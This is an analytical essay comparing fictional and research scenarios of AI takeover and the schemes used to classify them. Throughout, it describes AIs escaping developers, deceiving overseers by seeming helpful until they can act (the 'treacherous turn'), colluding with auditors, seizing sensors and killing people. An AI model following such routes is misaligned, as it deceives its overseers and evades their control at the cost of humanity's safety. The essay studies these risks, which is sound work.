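The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a story about an AI named Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it overnight on hard mathematical problems with an enormous amount of computing power. Training has left Sable with preferences that nobody intended, and it realises that it can't satisfy them under Galvanic's control. It escapes to outside computers, acquires money and gets people to work for it, often without knowing they are dealing with an AI. It then releases an engineered disease. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and labour, which gives Sable more resources and influence. Eventually Sable becomes superintelligent, and humanity dies as Sable uses the planet for its own purposes.

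Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to happen this way. They argue that the ending is much easier to predict than the path, just as a beginner who plays a chess champion can predict the winner but not the moves. *AI 2027* uses a similar chess comparison but describes each step anyway, on the grounds that a story without the steps would lose much of its value. Sable's route to power is therefore best read as an illustration, because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about the failure and the ending.

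The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which people use AI to take over the world. The Omega Team, a secret group within a company, builds an AI called Prometheus that redesigns itself several times in one day. The team keeps it isolated from the internet and uses it to earn money, first from online work and then from films and new technology. The team also buys influence over the news and politics, and eventually runs the world through an international alliance. Prometheus obeys the team throughout, although Tegmark later considers how it might have escaped.

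| | Who takes power | Route | Failure | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Agent-5, then an AI that merges American and Chinese interests | Persuasion, and handovers by companies, governments and armies | Misaligned goals, and a race that nobody stops | Almost everyone dies |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | A committee of officials and executives, with an obedient AI | Concentrated computing power and a treaty arranged by AIs | Too few checks on the committee, and a misaligned AI in China | People survive, but may lose democracy |
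| *If Anyone Builds It* | Sable, an escaped AI | Escape, hidden influence, a pandemic and dependence | Preferences that nobody intended | Everyone dies |
| *Life 3.0* | The Omega Team, with an obedient AI | Wealth, media and political persuasion | People use AI to seize power in secret | One group runs the world |

In two of the four plots, people end up in control. Labeling all four "AI takeover" would hide the difference between an AI that disobeys and one that obeys the wrong people. Better alignment might save the victims in the first and third rows, but it would make the Omega Team's position more secure.

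The two stories of extinction also use similar events in different ways. Sable releases its disease as part of its route to power, to make people more dependent on AI, whereas Consensus-1 uses biological weapons when it already controls nearly everything. Sable has to escape from its developer, but Agent-4 stays in its data centre because it expects to gain more by appearing trustworthy. *AI 2027* treats an escape as possible but less likely. Stopping Sable might require tighter computer security, while stopping Agent-4 would require officials to refuse help that appears to be working.

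### How writers build these stories

The early chapters of *AI 2027* mostly extend trends. One is METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months afterwards. Over the two years that such a story covers, the slower rate multiplies the length by about eleven and the faster rate by 64. *AI 2027* describes its account up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and *AI 2027* says that progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

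The writers drafted the story one period at a time, asking what would follow from the period before, then discarded the whole draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first, as the continuation they found most plausible. They then returned to the committee's vote and looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control. This method makes each step follow from the last, but the plot still depends on where the writers put the branch. If they had put it at the theft of the model, for instance, the story would have seemed to be about security.

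More than a hundred people commented on drafts. CFG, a European think tank, collected expert comments on its own AI scenarios more formally, through structured feedback sessions with an independent group. It also asked other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, for informal feedback. These exchanges can catch mistakes, but they also mean that two scenarios with the same plot may not be independent evidence for it.

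*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as a president or the head of an AI company and decide what to do as a crisis develops, while a facilitator works out the consequences. Players have their own aims, so they may refuse to do things that a writer working alone could make a character do to suit the plot.

Role-play can also produce scenarios. In Intelligence Rising, a game that Avin helped to develop, teams act as governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 of these games and reported that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Both conclusions are plausible, but the games are better evidence that a sequence of decisions is possible than that it is likely, because the designers decide what players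 can buy, hide or threaten, and people may take risks in a game that they would not take in office.

### Starting from a list of routes

*Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, maps the routes that stories about uncontrollable AI could follow. The group drew this map as a first step towards writing such stories at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, an online research programme.

Their map starts from two variables. One is whether an AI acts on its own or as part of a "man-machine system", meaning people and AI that pursue a goal together, such as a company trying to raise its share price. The other is whether one system dominates or many compete. This gives four combinations:

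- Many man-machine systems compete, as they do today.
- Many autonomous AIs gradually take over more decisions, until society breaks down.
- One company or state uses AI to dominate the world.
- One autonomous AI dominates the world.

They then traced more specific routes between these positions. In one, people automate so much that they no longer understand the technology they depend on. In another, developers give a harmless language model the ability to act by itself, and it infers that surviving and gaining power would help it reach its goals. A route they call "takeover from within" begins with people who use AI to dominate others and come to rely on its decisions until they are figureheads. The map also includes accidents, in which even an obedient AI causes a disaster.

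The public stories fit this map quite well. The Omega Team is a dominant man-machine system, Sable is a single autonomous AI, and the race ending of *AI 2027* is largely a takeover from within. None of them ends with many autonomous AIs in control. A writer who starts with a plot may never notice such a gap, but could choose to fill it after seeing it on a map. After drawing their map, the camp's members published two stories, "Agentic Mess" and "A Friendly Face", both in June 2023. Two stories can cover only a small part of the map, which O'Connell and colleagues describe as preliminary and probably incomplete.

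O'Connell and colleagues also make the large assumption that an uncontrollable AI will be misaligned by default. They trace each route only to the point where people lose control, so the map can't sort stories by how they end. They argue that three of the map's four combinations are unstable and will tend towards the fourth, a single misaligned AI. Their reasoning is that rivals cooperate only while each has some lasting advantage, and an AI that improves faster than the others can acquire every advantage for itself.

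That argument leaves out the losses from fighting. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the stronger American AI makes a deal with the weaker Chinese one because it would lose more in a war than by giving up a share of the world's resources. O'Connell and colleagues consider a merger of goals but think domination far more likely. Nobody has evidence that could settle the matter, and a writer who accepted their view would have little reason to explore the other combinations.

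### The objection that these are film plots

Some critics, including the journalist Timothy B. Lee, object that such stories follow the conventions of film, in which an invention arrives suddenly in one heroic laboratory and what happens there decides the fate of the world. This suits a film because an audience can follow one laboratory more easily than many. Real technologies usually spread through many organisations, and other people have time to copy them, regulate them or build defences.

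The objection applies most clearly to *Life 3.0*, in which a secret team's AI improves itself several times in a day, and to Sable's night of mathematics. It applies less to the pace of *AI 2027*, where progress takes years and passes through a series of named models. But *AI 2027* does have a leading laboratory, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by early 2026 the real gap between the top American companies was more like zero to two months. A story with several equal laboratories would need a different plot, because one committee could not decide for all of them. The outcome would not necessarily be safer, since each company would have even less time to stop and investigate a suspicious model.

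Other critics reject *AI 2027* entirely. Newsroom America reports that Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, called it "Big Tech fan fiction", and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". *AI 2027* has always been open about its storytelling. Alexander rewrote the other authors' material to make it more engaging, and they joke that he wrote the fun parts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario because such work can help people notice important questions, though he added that nobody can see the future.

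Researchers who write these stories mainly reply that a concrete story exposes its assumptions to criticism. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine, even when a particular hypothesis is unlikely. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. Lawfare uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for the related practice of testing a policy by writing out how it would work.

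Some evidence supports this reply. The authors corrected a graph of AI's coding ability that they had drawn wrongly, which changed the measured rate of real progress from 66 per cent of the expected pace to 104 per cent. The predictions are also specific enough for outsiders to check, unlike a claim that AI will "transform society". *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, gives each prediction its own page, with evidence for and against it and a note of what would change the verdict.

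The same defence works less well for the takeover itself. Critics can check a forecast of revenue within a year, but they can't yet check whether a superintelligence could win over a government by giving good advice. A detailed plot also exposes only the assumptions its writers put on the page. One reader of *AI 2040* complained that it leaves out the possibility that the American government takes over the AI companies, although the politics might well push in that direction. *AI 2027* tried to draw out objections of this kind by offering prizes for alternative scenarios and asking Anthropic and OpenAI to write ten-page versions. A critic who finds a single leading laboratory implausible could write a scenario in which five companies reach Agent-4's level in the same month.

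## Classifications built by reasoning about cause and intent

A researcher can also classify AI takeovers without collecting any stories, by asking what could go wrong in principle and sorting the answers. Such a scheme can include events that no novelist or forecaster has described. But its categories depend heavily on whether the researcher first asks what was wrong with the AI's goal, when the AI became dangerous, who meant to kill, or how things ended, so the same event can fall under very different headings in different schemes.

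### Bostrom's malignant failures

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how a project to build a superintelligence could fail. Many failures would do little harm, because a badly built machine often doesn't do much. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines a failure as malignant if it causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, adds that nobody gets a second try after such a failure. A malignant failure also requires the developers to have succeeded at almost everything else, since a weak AI couldn't do that much damage.

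Bostrom describes three kinds of malignant failure. In perverse instantiation, the AI achieves the goal its makers gave it, but in a way they never intended. In a commentary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, John Danaher works through Bostrom's example of an AI told to make people smile. It could tell jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a grin would be more reliable. If the programmers forbid it to touch the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A superintelligence would understand that nobody wanted this, but its goal is what the programmers wrote, so it would use its knowledge of what they meant mainly to decide what to pretend to want.

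In infrastructure profusion, the AI turns enormous resources into equipment for some goal and leaves nothing for people. Bostrom imagines an AI that is told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into a computer to do it. Setting a modest goal may not help. An AI that only has to make a million paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, because its sensors or its counting might be wrong. If it has no other goal, it has reason to use any resources that would slightly reduce the chance of an error. Programmers could tell it to stop once it is 95 per cent sure, but Bostrom replies that it might still reach 95 per cent by a method no person would have chosen.

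Mind crime, the last of Bostrom's three malignant failure modes, happens inside the machine. An AI that wants to understand human psychology might simulate conscious people and delete them afterward. This fits Bostrom's definition of malignant failure poorly. One member of the reading group noted that real people could carry on with their lives, and that it could easily happen twice.

The other two kinds overlap. Wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal instead of earning the reward, appears under perverse instantiation in *Superintelligence 12* and under infrastructure profusion in the IEET commentary. Both placements are reasonable, because the AI satisfies its goal in an unintended way and may then take every available resource to keep the signal at its maximum. Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special case of perverse instantiation, which would leave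 Bostrom with one main category instead of two.

How likely any of this is depends on whether developers would build an AI with a single open-ended goal. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that being clever is different from wanting something, so even a superhumanly intelligent robot would have no particular reason to depose its masters. Bostrom agrees that intelligence doesn't determine goals, but argues that nearly any final goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, and that people are made of resources and depend on them. Critics in the reading group answered that sensible designs would balance many goals and settle for good-enough results. If they are right, Bostrom's categories apply to a design that developers could avoid, though someone could still build it.

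Bostrom's three kinds of failure also mostly concern goals that developers write down, whereas the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* has goals that emerged from its training. Another reader proposed adding "value drift", in which the AI changes until it no longer does what its makers asked, and this would fit the *AI 2027* case more closely.

In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom describes the best-known idea in this part of the debate, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real goal once nobody can stop it. The term describes a pattern over time rather than a type of faulty goal. The AI doesn't need to have planned the turn from the start. One that wants to please its sponsor may be sincerely helpful for years, until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's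 brain. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence that an AI is safe from any of the three failures.

### Yampolskiy's grid

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI can become dangerous. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, considered it the first systematic attempt to do so. He sorted the pathways by stage (before or after deployment) and by four causes. Three causes are external to the AI (someone's deliberate act, a mistake, or something in the environment), and the fourth is a change the AI makes to itself.

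| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) Someone builds a weapon or a criminal tool, or sabotages a system during development | (b) Someone hacks a safe system, gives it harmful orders, or helps an unsafe one escape from a laboratory |
| By mistake | (c) Designers leave bugs, choose a bad goal, or fail to make the system accept correction | (d) The system misunderstands a command, or a user gives it a careless one |
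| From the environment | (e) People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | (f) A cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect changes a single bit in the hardware |
| Independently | (g) A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | (h) A superhuman system removes its safeguards, or acts benign for years and then takes over |

Some of these cells are much more plausible than others. Yampolskiy calls the events in (f) highly rare and includes them because their probability isn't zero. Even the strange cells can be useful for comparison. In one of his examples for (b), a hacker reverses a plus or minus sign in the goal of a medical AI, which then tries to cause as many cancers as possible. A cosmic ray could in principle do something similar. The damage would be the same, but preventing it would require different defenses, such as better passwords against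 the hacker and more reliable hardware against the cosmic ray.

The columns are hard to apply because an AI can acquire a dangerous property at one time and act on it at another, and Yampolskiy doesn't consistently classify by either time. He places the treacherous turn in (h), after deployment, although in Bostrom's account the faulty goal is usually there from the beginning. He puts systems that protect people too strictly in (d), also after deployment. That would include the robots of "With Folded Hands", although their inventor gave them their Prime Directive before he released them. Yampolskiy also acknowledges that the two columns are hard to separate for a self-improving AI, and suggests dividing those cases by whether the AI has reached human-level ability.

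Yampolskiy says most problems would fit several cells, and he put each one where he thought it most likely to occur. A few don't fit well in any cell. For example, an AI that the Islamic State correctly built to enforce its version of religious law would look malevolent in the West, and a Western AI enforcing liberal democracy would look malevolent to the Islamic State. He lists both under mistakes, although he describes them as doing exactly what their designers wanted.

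The rows also mix intent ("on purpose" and "by mistake") with who acted ("independently"), so a coder can't record whether an AI that acted independently meant to cause harm. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) ran into similar limits in *The AI Risk Repository* when they started from the grid to sort risks from published papers. After three rounds of changes, they had split it into three variables: whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Each variable also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The new variables distinguish a deliberate killing by an AI from an AI's blunder, which the original grid could not do.

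Yampolskiy also argued that the most dangerous AI is one made malevolent on purpose, because a hostile designer can include every other kind of flaw. He added that people who dismiss AI risk can hope that engineers will fix accidental side effects, but not harm that the designer wanted. Both points are sound, but they concern how bad such a system could be and how hard it would be to defend against, not how likely anyone is to build it. A malicious designer may also build an AI that obeys, in which case people hold the power, as the Omega Team does in *Life 3.0*.

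### Codes for consequence, agency, preventability and stage

Four years later, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, replaced the single cell with a string of codes. They wanted to help people choose a response to a failure, so they recorded more about each one:

- **Consequences** can fall on individuals, corporations or communities, and can be physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural. Nine of the eighteen possible pairs have a code.
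- **Agency** is the degree of human intention behind the failure. It is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if somebody could have, intentional if somebody caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if somebody meant to do harm.
- **Preventability** runs from trivially preventable, through preventable with some or great difficulty, to unpreventable.
- **Lifecycle stage** is the point at which the failure entered the product: concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning.

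A failure can have several codes under one heading. Most of Scott and Yampolskiy's examples are real, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray, but they also coded a few films.

| | *The Terminator* | *Colossus* |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Physical, emotional, financial (CIP, CIE, CIF) | Mental, emotional (CIM, CIE) |
| Corporations | Financial (CCF) | None |
| Communities | Financial, social, cultural (CYF, CYS, CYC) | Social, cultural (CYS, CYC) |
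| Agency | Negligent and intentional (AN, AI) | Negligent and intentional (AN, AI) |
| Preventability | Preventable with great difficulty (PD) | Preventable with great difficulty (PD) |
| Stage | Concept and operation (LC, LO) | Concept and operation (LC, LO) |

The two films' codes differ only on consequences. They don't capture that Skynet turns on its makers while Colossus pursues the goal its makers gave it, because the agency code covers only human intentions, not the AI's.

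(Scott and Yampolskiy also coded *Her* as an accidental design failure with emotional consequences for individuals, even though they thought it left most of the people involved better off. A consequence in their scheme can be good.)

### Whether a second coder would agree

Scott and Yampolskiy concede that the codes for preventability and agency unavoidably involve some subjective judgement. They don't report having anyone else code the same cases. Going through the two films again suggests a second coder would change several entries.

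The most obvious omission is a code for physical harm in *Colossus*, where the computer's nuclear explosions kill people. Scott and Yampolskiy summarise the plot as an AI that imprisons humanity to end conflict, and they seem to have based their coding on that summary.

Preventability depends on when the coder imagines someone stepping in. Before the handover, either government could have prevented the disaster by keeping a person in charge of launching missiles, which sounds trivially preventable. Once the computers are running, "unpreventable" is closer to the truth. "Preventable with great difficulty" is perhaps an average of the two, but another coder might well choose one or the other. Agency similarly depends on whose intent the coder considers. "Intentional" presumably refers to the decision to build the system, because no person in either film wants the result. A coder judging Skynet's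 intent would have chosen "malicious".

The Jaccard index gives a rough idea of how much such changes matter. It divides the number of labels that two codings share by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical codings score 1. *The Terminator* has twelve codes and *Colossus* has nine, and they share eight:

J = 8 / (12 + 9 − 8) = 8 / 13 ≈ 0.62

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of how organisations respond to AI incidents, reports an agreement index of 0.66 between two people who labelled the same records. That is barely higher than the agreement between Scott and Yampolskiy's descriptions of two different films, though the comparison is loose because the schemes differ. If coders of films disagreed as much, a reader could not tell from the codes alone whether two entries described different stories or the same one.

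Only the harm codes separate these two films, and those codes may be especially unreliable. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a classification of AI security incidents, three of the authors tagged the same five incidents and reached agreement scores between 0.65 and 0.78. They disagreed most about harm, partly because two of them had much less background in it than the third. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) also identifies variation between annotators as a challenge for a widely used harm taxonomy. Clearer instructions and a rule about whether to code the whole film or only the takeover would probably help.

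### A tree that asks who meant to kill

Critch and Tsimerman's tree sorts omnicides (killings of all or almost all people) by who, if anyone, intended them. It has far fewer places where coders can disagree. They wrote it for people who accept that experts are worried about extinction but ask how it could happen, so each branch comes with a story.

- **Nobody intends to kill.** Robots gradually become the workers, customers and voters who matter. Farmland gives way to solar panels and most people starve.
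- **States.** Rival countries program drone fleets to answer any border violation automatically, and the responses escalate into a world war.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a disease against which only its staff have a vaccine.
- **Individuals.** A small group that wants humanity to end rehearses an attack in simulated worlds and then carries it out.
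- **AI.** A social media system that wants to survive gets hold of a more general AI. The two take power, win a war with the help of human supporters, and later use the remaining people as raw material.

These five branches cover every case by construction. Either nobody intended to kill, or the intention belonged to an AI or to people acting through states, through other institutions, or as individuals. Critch and Tsimerman say that preventing all five is logically necessary for human survival. Bostrom's list isn't guaranteed to be complete, because there could be a fourth kind of malignant failure that he didn't think of.

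Their use of "intentional" is wider than most readers would expect. They borrow a principle from the law of homicide, under which someone who sets out to murder one person is also guilty of murdering any bystanders killed in the attempt. If a government means to kill some enemy soldiers and the conflict kills nearly everyone, they count the whole catastrophe as intentional. In their story about states, the leaders want to look tough and defend their borders, and no one wants humanity to end.

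The rule leaves some doubt about how to classify Critch and Tsimerman's own examples. In the story they classify as unintentional, machines kill human protesters "as pests" shortly before most of the remaining humans starve. A strict coder could call this an intent to kill and move the story to the AI branch. Critch and Tsimerman could answer that hunger causes most of the deaths, but then a coder has to decide which deaths led to which. The branches still cover every case, but two people may not choose the same branch for a given case.

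It also does not show how likely any branch is. Having five branches is no reason to give each a probability of 20 per cent. Dividing institutions into companies and religious movements would make six branches without changing anything in the world. A branch could also contain many detailed stories and still be very improbable.

The tree does little to separate scenarios by mechanism either. A company spreads a disease in Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, and an AI does so in *AI 2027*. These events belong to different branches, although a hospital would need the same preparations for both. The unintentional branch can include both a slow loss of farmland and a sudden laboratory accident, which have almost nothing in common except that nobody intended them.

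Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out remedies. They argue that any way to prevent omnicide gives somebody the power to prevent it, and that who should have this power is a political question outside their scope. They do say that each branch calls for different measures. This is broadly true, since arms control targets states and policing targets individuals, but measures against unintended deaths would depend almost entirely on the mechanism that causes them.

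*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether a classification of AI incidents can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Critch and Tsimerman's tree suggests how this trade-off works. Adding a level for mechanism would make the tree more informative, but nobody can list every mechanism in advance, so that level would need an "other" category.

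### Sorting by how things end

In *Life 3.0*, the book that opens with the Omega Team, Max Tegmark instead classifies futures by what the world looks like afterwards. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises his twelve possibilities, which can be grouped by who holds power at the end.

- **An AI has power over people.** A *benevolent dictator* enforces strict rules that most people approve of. A *protector god* makes people happier but hides so well that many doubt it exists. A *gatekeeper* interferes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. A *zookeeper* keeps some people alive, and they feel like animals in a zoo.
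- **AI replaces people.** *Conquerors* get rid of humanity as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. *Descendants* also replace humanity, but gracefully, so that people regard them as worthy heirs.
- **People control the AI.** An *enslaved god* produces wealth and technology for whoever confines it, for good or ill.
- **Nobody rules alone.** In a *libertarian utopia*, property rights let humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and superintelligences live in peace. In an *egalitarian utopia*, humans, cyborgs and uploads share a world without property.
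- **Superintelligence never arrives.** A surveillance state bans the research (*1984*), society gives up modern technology (*reversion*), or humanity destroys itself in some other way (*self-destruction*).

Only some of these are takeovers. The conquerors and the zookeeper clearly qualify, because people would not endorse their goals. The benevolent dictator is harder to classify because it makes all the important decisions, but most people are glad that it does.

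Tegmark's list also classifies endings that people survive, which the Critch and Tsimerman tree leaves out. Colossus seems to fit the list's zookeeper category at the end of its film. If most people later came to accept its rule, it would count as a benevolent dictator instead, even if its behavior stayed the same.

Sorting scenarios by how people feel about the AI is unreliable when the AI can change those feelings. If the robots in "With Folded Hands" operated on everyone's brain, as they do on their inventor's, most people would approve of them, and the robots would qualify as benevolent by Conn's short definition. In Bostrom's scheme, the same operation would count as a perverse instantiation. Anyone using Tegmark's list to classify takeovers would need a rule that discounts approval the AI produced by force.

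End states also don't show what caused them. Conquerors could win because of a programming error, a race between countries or a hacker, and the list doesn't help a reader who fears that ending decide which to guard against. It does help people consider what they would want if things went well, which the causal schemes ignore. For example, it distinguishes an unhappy zoo from a well-run dictatorship, even though both may begin with the same handover of power.

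### Accident, misuse and structure

Policy discussions tend to use only two categories. *Accidents* occur when AI systems behave in ways nobody intended, and *misuse* occurs when people use them unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both terms draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Policies then focus on that step, for example through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for criminals.

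Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed adding a *structural* perspective to the categories of accident and misuse. It looks at how technology changes the incentives around people and how those incentives shape the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Some historians think its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

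Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify a risk by asking whether changing one person's or organisation's behaviour would greatly reduce it. If it would, accident or misuse is a good description. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. By this test, the risk in *Colossus* is structural, because the Soviet computer would still have been there if the American engineer had been more cautious.

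The 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian shows how much the choice of perspective can alter the record. Scott and Yampolskiy describe a car that wrongly dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm, and they code the crash as a negligent failure in testing that was preventable with some difficulty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look at earlier causes. According to the investigations they cite, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. The engineers worried that sudden stops would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project. "Negligent" is still a fair code, but a reader relying on it alone would look for more careful engineers and might not think to change the incentives that the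 longer account describes.

Negligence is also hard to place under the original terms, accident and misuse. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant places negligent but unintended harm between the two. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the label matters because a company might prefer one that sounds like bad luck. Scott and Yampolskiy avoid the problem by coding accidental and negligent failures separately.

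Zwetsloot and Dafoe present structure as a way of looking at any risk, including ones that seem to be accidents, rather than as a third category beside the other two. A competitive market may be the reason that an accident happened, so a coder who allows only one label per case would lose most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add.

### One story under six schemes

The race ending of *AI 2027* can be classified under all six schemes. In it, misaligned AIs gain power through persuasion and official handovers, and later kill almost everyone. The placements below are judgements, and another reader could dispute several of them.

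| Scheme | Where the story goes | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's failures | Infrastructure profusion | The final AI, Consensus-1, wants the land that people occupy |
| Yampolskiy | Cell (c), (g) or (h) | Training produces bad goals, an AI shapes its successor, and it hides what it wants |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Physical harm to individuals, negligent, introduced in development | The company's training creates the problem, and the committee keeps using the model despite warnings |
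| Critch and Tsimerman | Intentional killing by AI | The AI kills deliberately, and no state or person plans the deaths |
| Tegmark's end states | Conquerors | AI removes people as a waste of resources |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident and structure | Nobody intends the AI's goals, and fear of a Chinese rival keeps the company going |

These answers mostly don't contradict each other. "Conquerors" describes the ending and "negligent" describes the company, so both can be true. Sidhu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about databases of real incidents, where several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. They say competing legal definitions do conflict, because a definition determines what a company has to report. The three possible cells in Yampolskiy's row, however, reflect uncertainty within one scheme, so two coders would have to agree on a rule before counting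 cases.

The choice of row would also affect which safeguard looks most urgent. Someone who read only the Bostrom row might work on specifying goals, and someone who read only the last row might work on a treaty with China. Either could have helped in the story, but a better-specified goal would have done little good unless training also made the AI adopt it.

None of the table's six rows records the route to power. If Agent-5 had broken into the military's computers and seized them in a night, instead of winning officials over with good advice, the goals, the race, the deliberate killing and the ending could all be the same, so every entry could stay as it is.

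## Comparing seven research scenarios on shared variables

Clarke and Martin started with existing stories and derived variables from them, whereas schemes based on causes start with categories and fit stories to them. By 2021, several researchers had published detailed accounts of AI takeover, and Clarke and Martin found it hard to tell how the accounts differed or what each one assumed. They chose seven prominent accounts, looked for the fewest variables that would distinguish them, and put the values in a table. They warned that they might have misread other people's stories and asked for corrections, and later noted that they had received none.

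The comparison uses three variables: speed, polarity (one system or many) and type of misalignment (outer or inner). Speed means whether AI abilities suddenly jump far beyond what past progress would suggest.

Clarke and Martin also list secondary variables, such as how strongly competition pushes people to use risky systems, what makes the takeover irreversible, and whether the AIs resemble one another or cooperate. All seven scenarios have the same value for two more variables: how well the AIs carry out long-term plans and how general their abilities are. The comparison therefore doesn't cover takeover by an AI that is highly capable in only one area, and Clarke and Martin asked other people to write such scenarios.

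Three yes-or-no variables allow eight combinations, but three of the seven scenarios share the same one. All three are slow, involve many systems and have outer misalignment. Clarke and Martin separate them by how far the training objective is from what people want. None of the seven scenarios describes a sudden takeover by many systems with inner misalignment.

### The seven scenarios

The most familiar scenario is the "brain in a box", which many readers know from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One AI becomes superintelligent very quickly, in a world that otherwise looks like today's, and then nobody can stop it. The scenario has two versions, the first with outer misalignment and the second with inner misalignment. Clarke and Martin doubt that the type of misalignment changes how the scenario unfolds, except that people might find it easier to bargain with an AI in its early stages if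 they understand its goal.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that failure will probably look different, and describes it in two parts. The first is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can use trial and error to find what persuades a voter named Bob to support its candidate, but nobody can use it in the same way to help Bob work out which candidate would bring about the society he wants. As AI takes over more of the world's work, it gets better at measurable tasks. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. People correct each bad measure until the corrections become too complicated for them. Christiano calls this ending a "whimper".

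The other part ends with a "bang". Developers keep whatever systems score well in training, and a system that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well gets it a larger role. Testing for helpfulness then trains it to seem helpful. Such systems behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems then fail, the failures spread to others, and people can't recover. Christiano describes another version without visible destruction, in which military leaders one day give an order and find that it isn't carried out.

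In a later story about sensors, Christiano describes a society that can no longer follow what automated factories and armies do, so it judges them by results. One factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by penalising AI systems whenever a fraud comes to light and by adding cameras and auditors. This works for years, but eventually only another machine can check what the machines report. The machines then seize the sensors, make them show good results forever, and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere. Christiano meant this as a case in which alignment is somewhat harder than he expects but society handles AI better. One of the story's main assumptions is that all the machines' goals grow naturally out of their training objectives, which he considered among its least realistic parts.

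Two scenarios come from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the "Production Web", companies let software manage their staff because those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another until they can run without people. Their goods are so cheap that regulators, who apply competition law based on consumer welfare, find no harm to punish. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the factories and can't shut them down, and the factories use up the farmland, water and oxygen. The "Flash Economy" is a faster version. Automated trading organisations do business with almost every major company within five months, and three of them later divide up the Earth to avoid fighting over it.

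The last scenario, from Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), is a slow takeover by a single winner. Kokotajlo assumed that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world, noting that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough. Companies sometimes have leads of that length, so he put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

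Kokotajlo later identified a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If progress speeds up by a factor of *s*, the lead needed for conquest shrinks from 30 years to 30/*s*. But if the leader's stock of secret ideas stays the same, its rivals can match that stock *s* times as fast, so a three-year lead shrinks to 3/*s*. The leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs, whatever the value of *s*. A project that makes much of the world's progress itself could avoid this problem, and Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start would probably succeed. The scenario remains possible, but it requires a much more dominant company than he first supposed.

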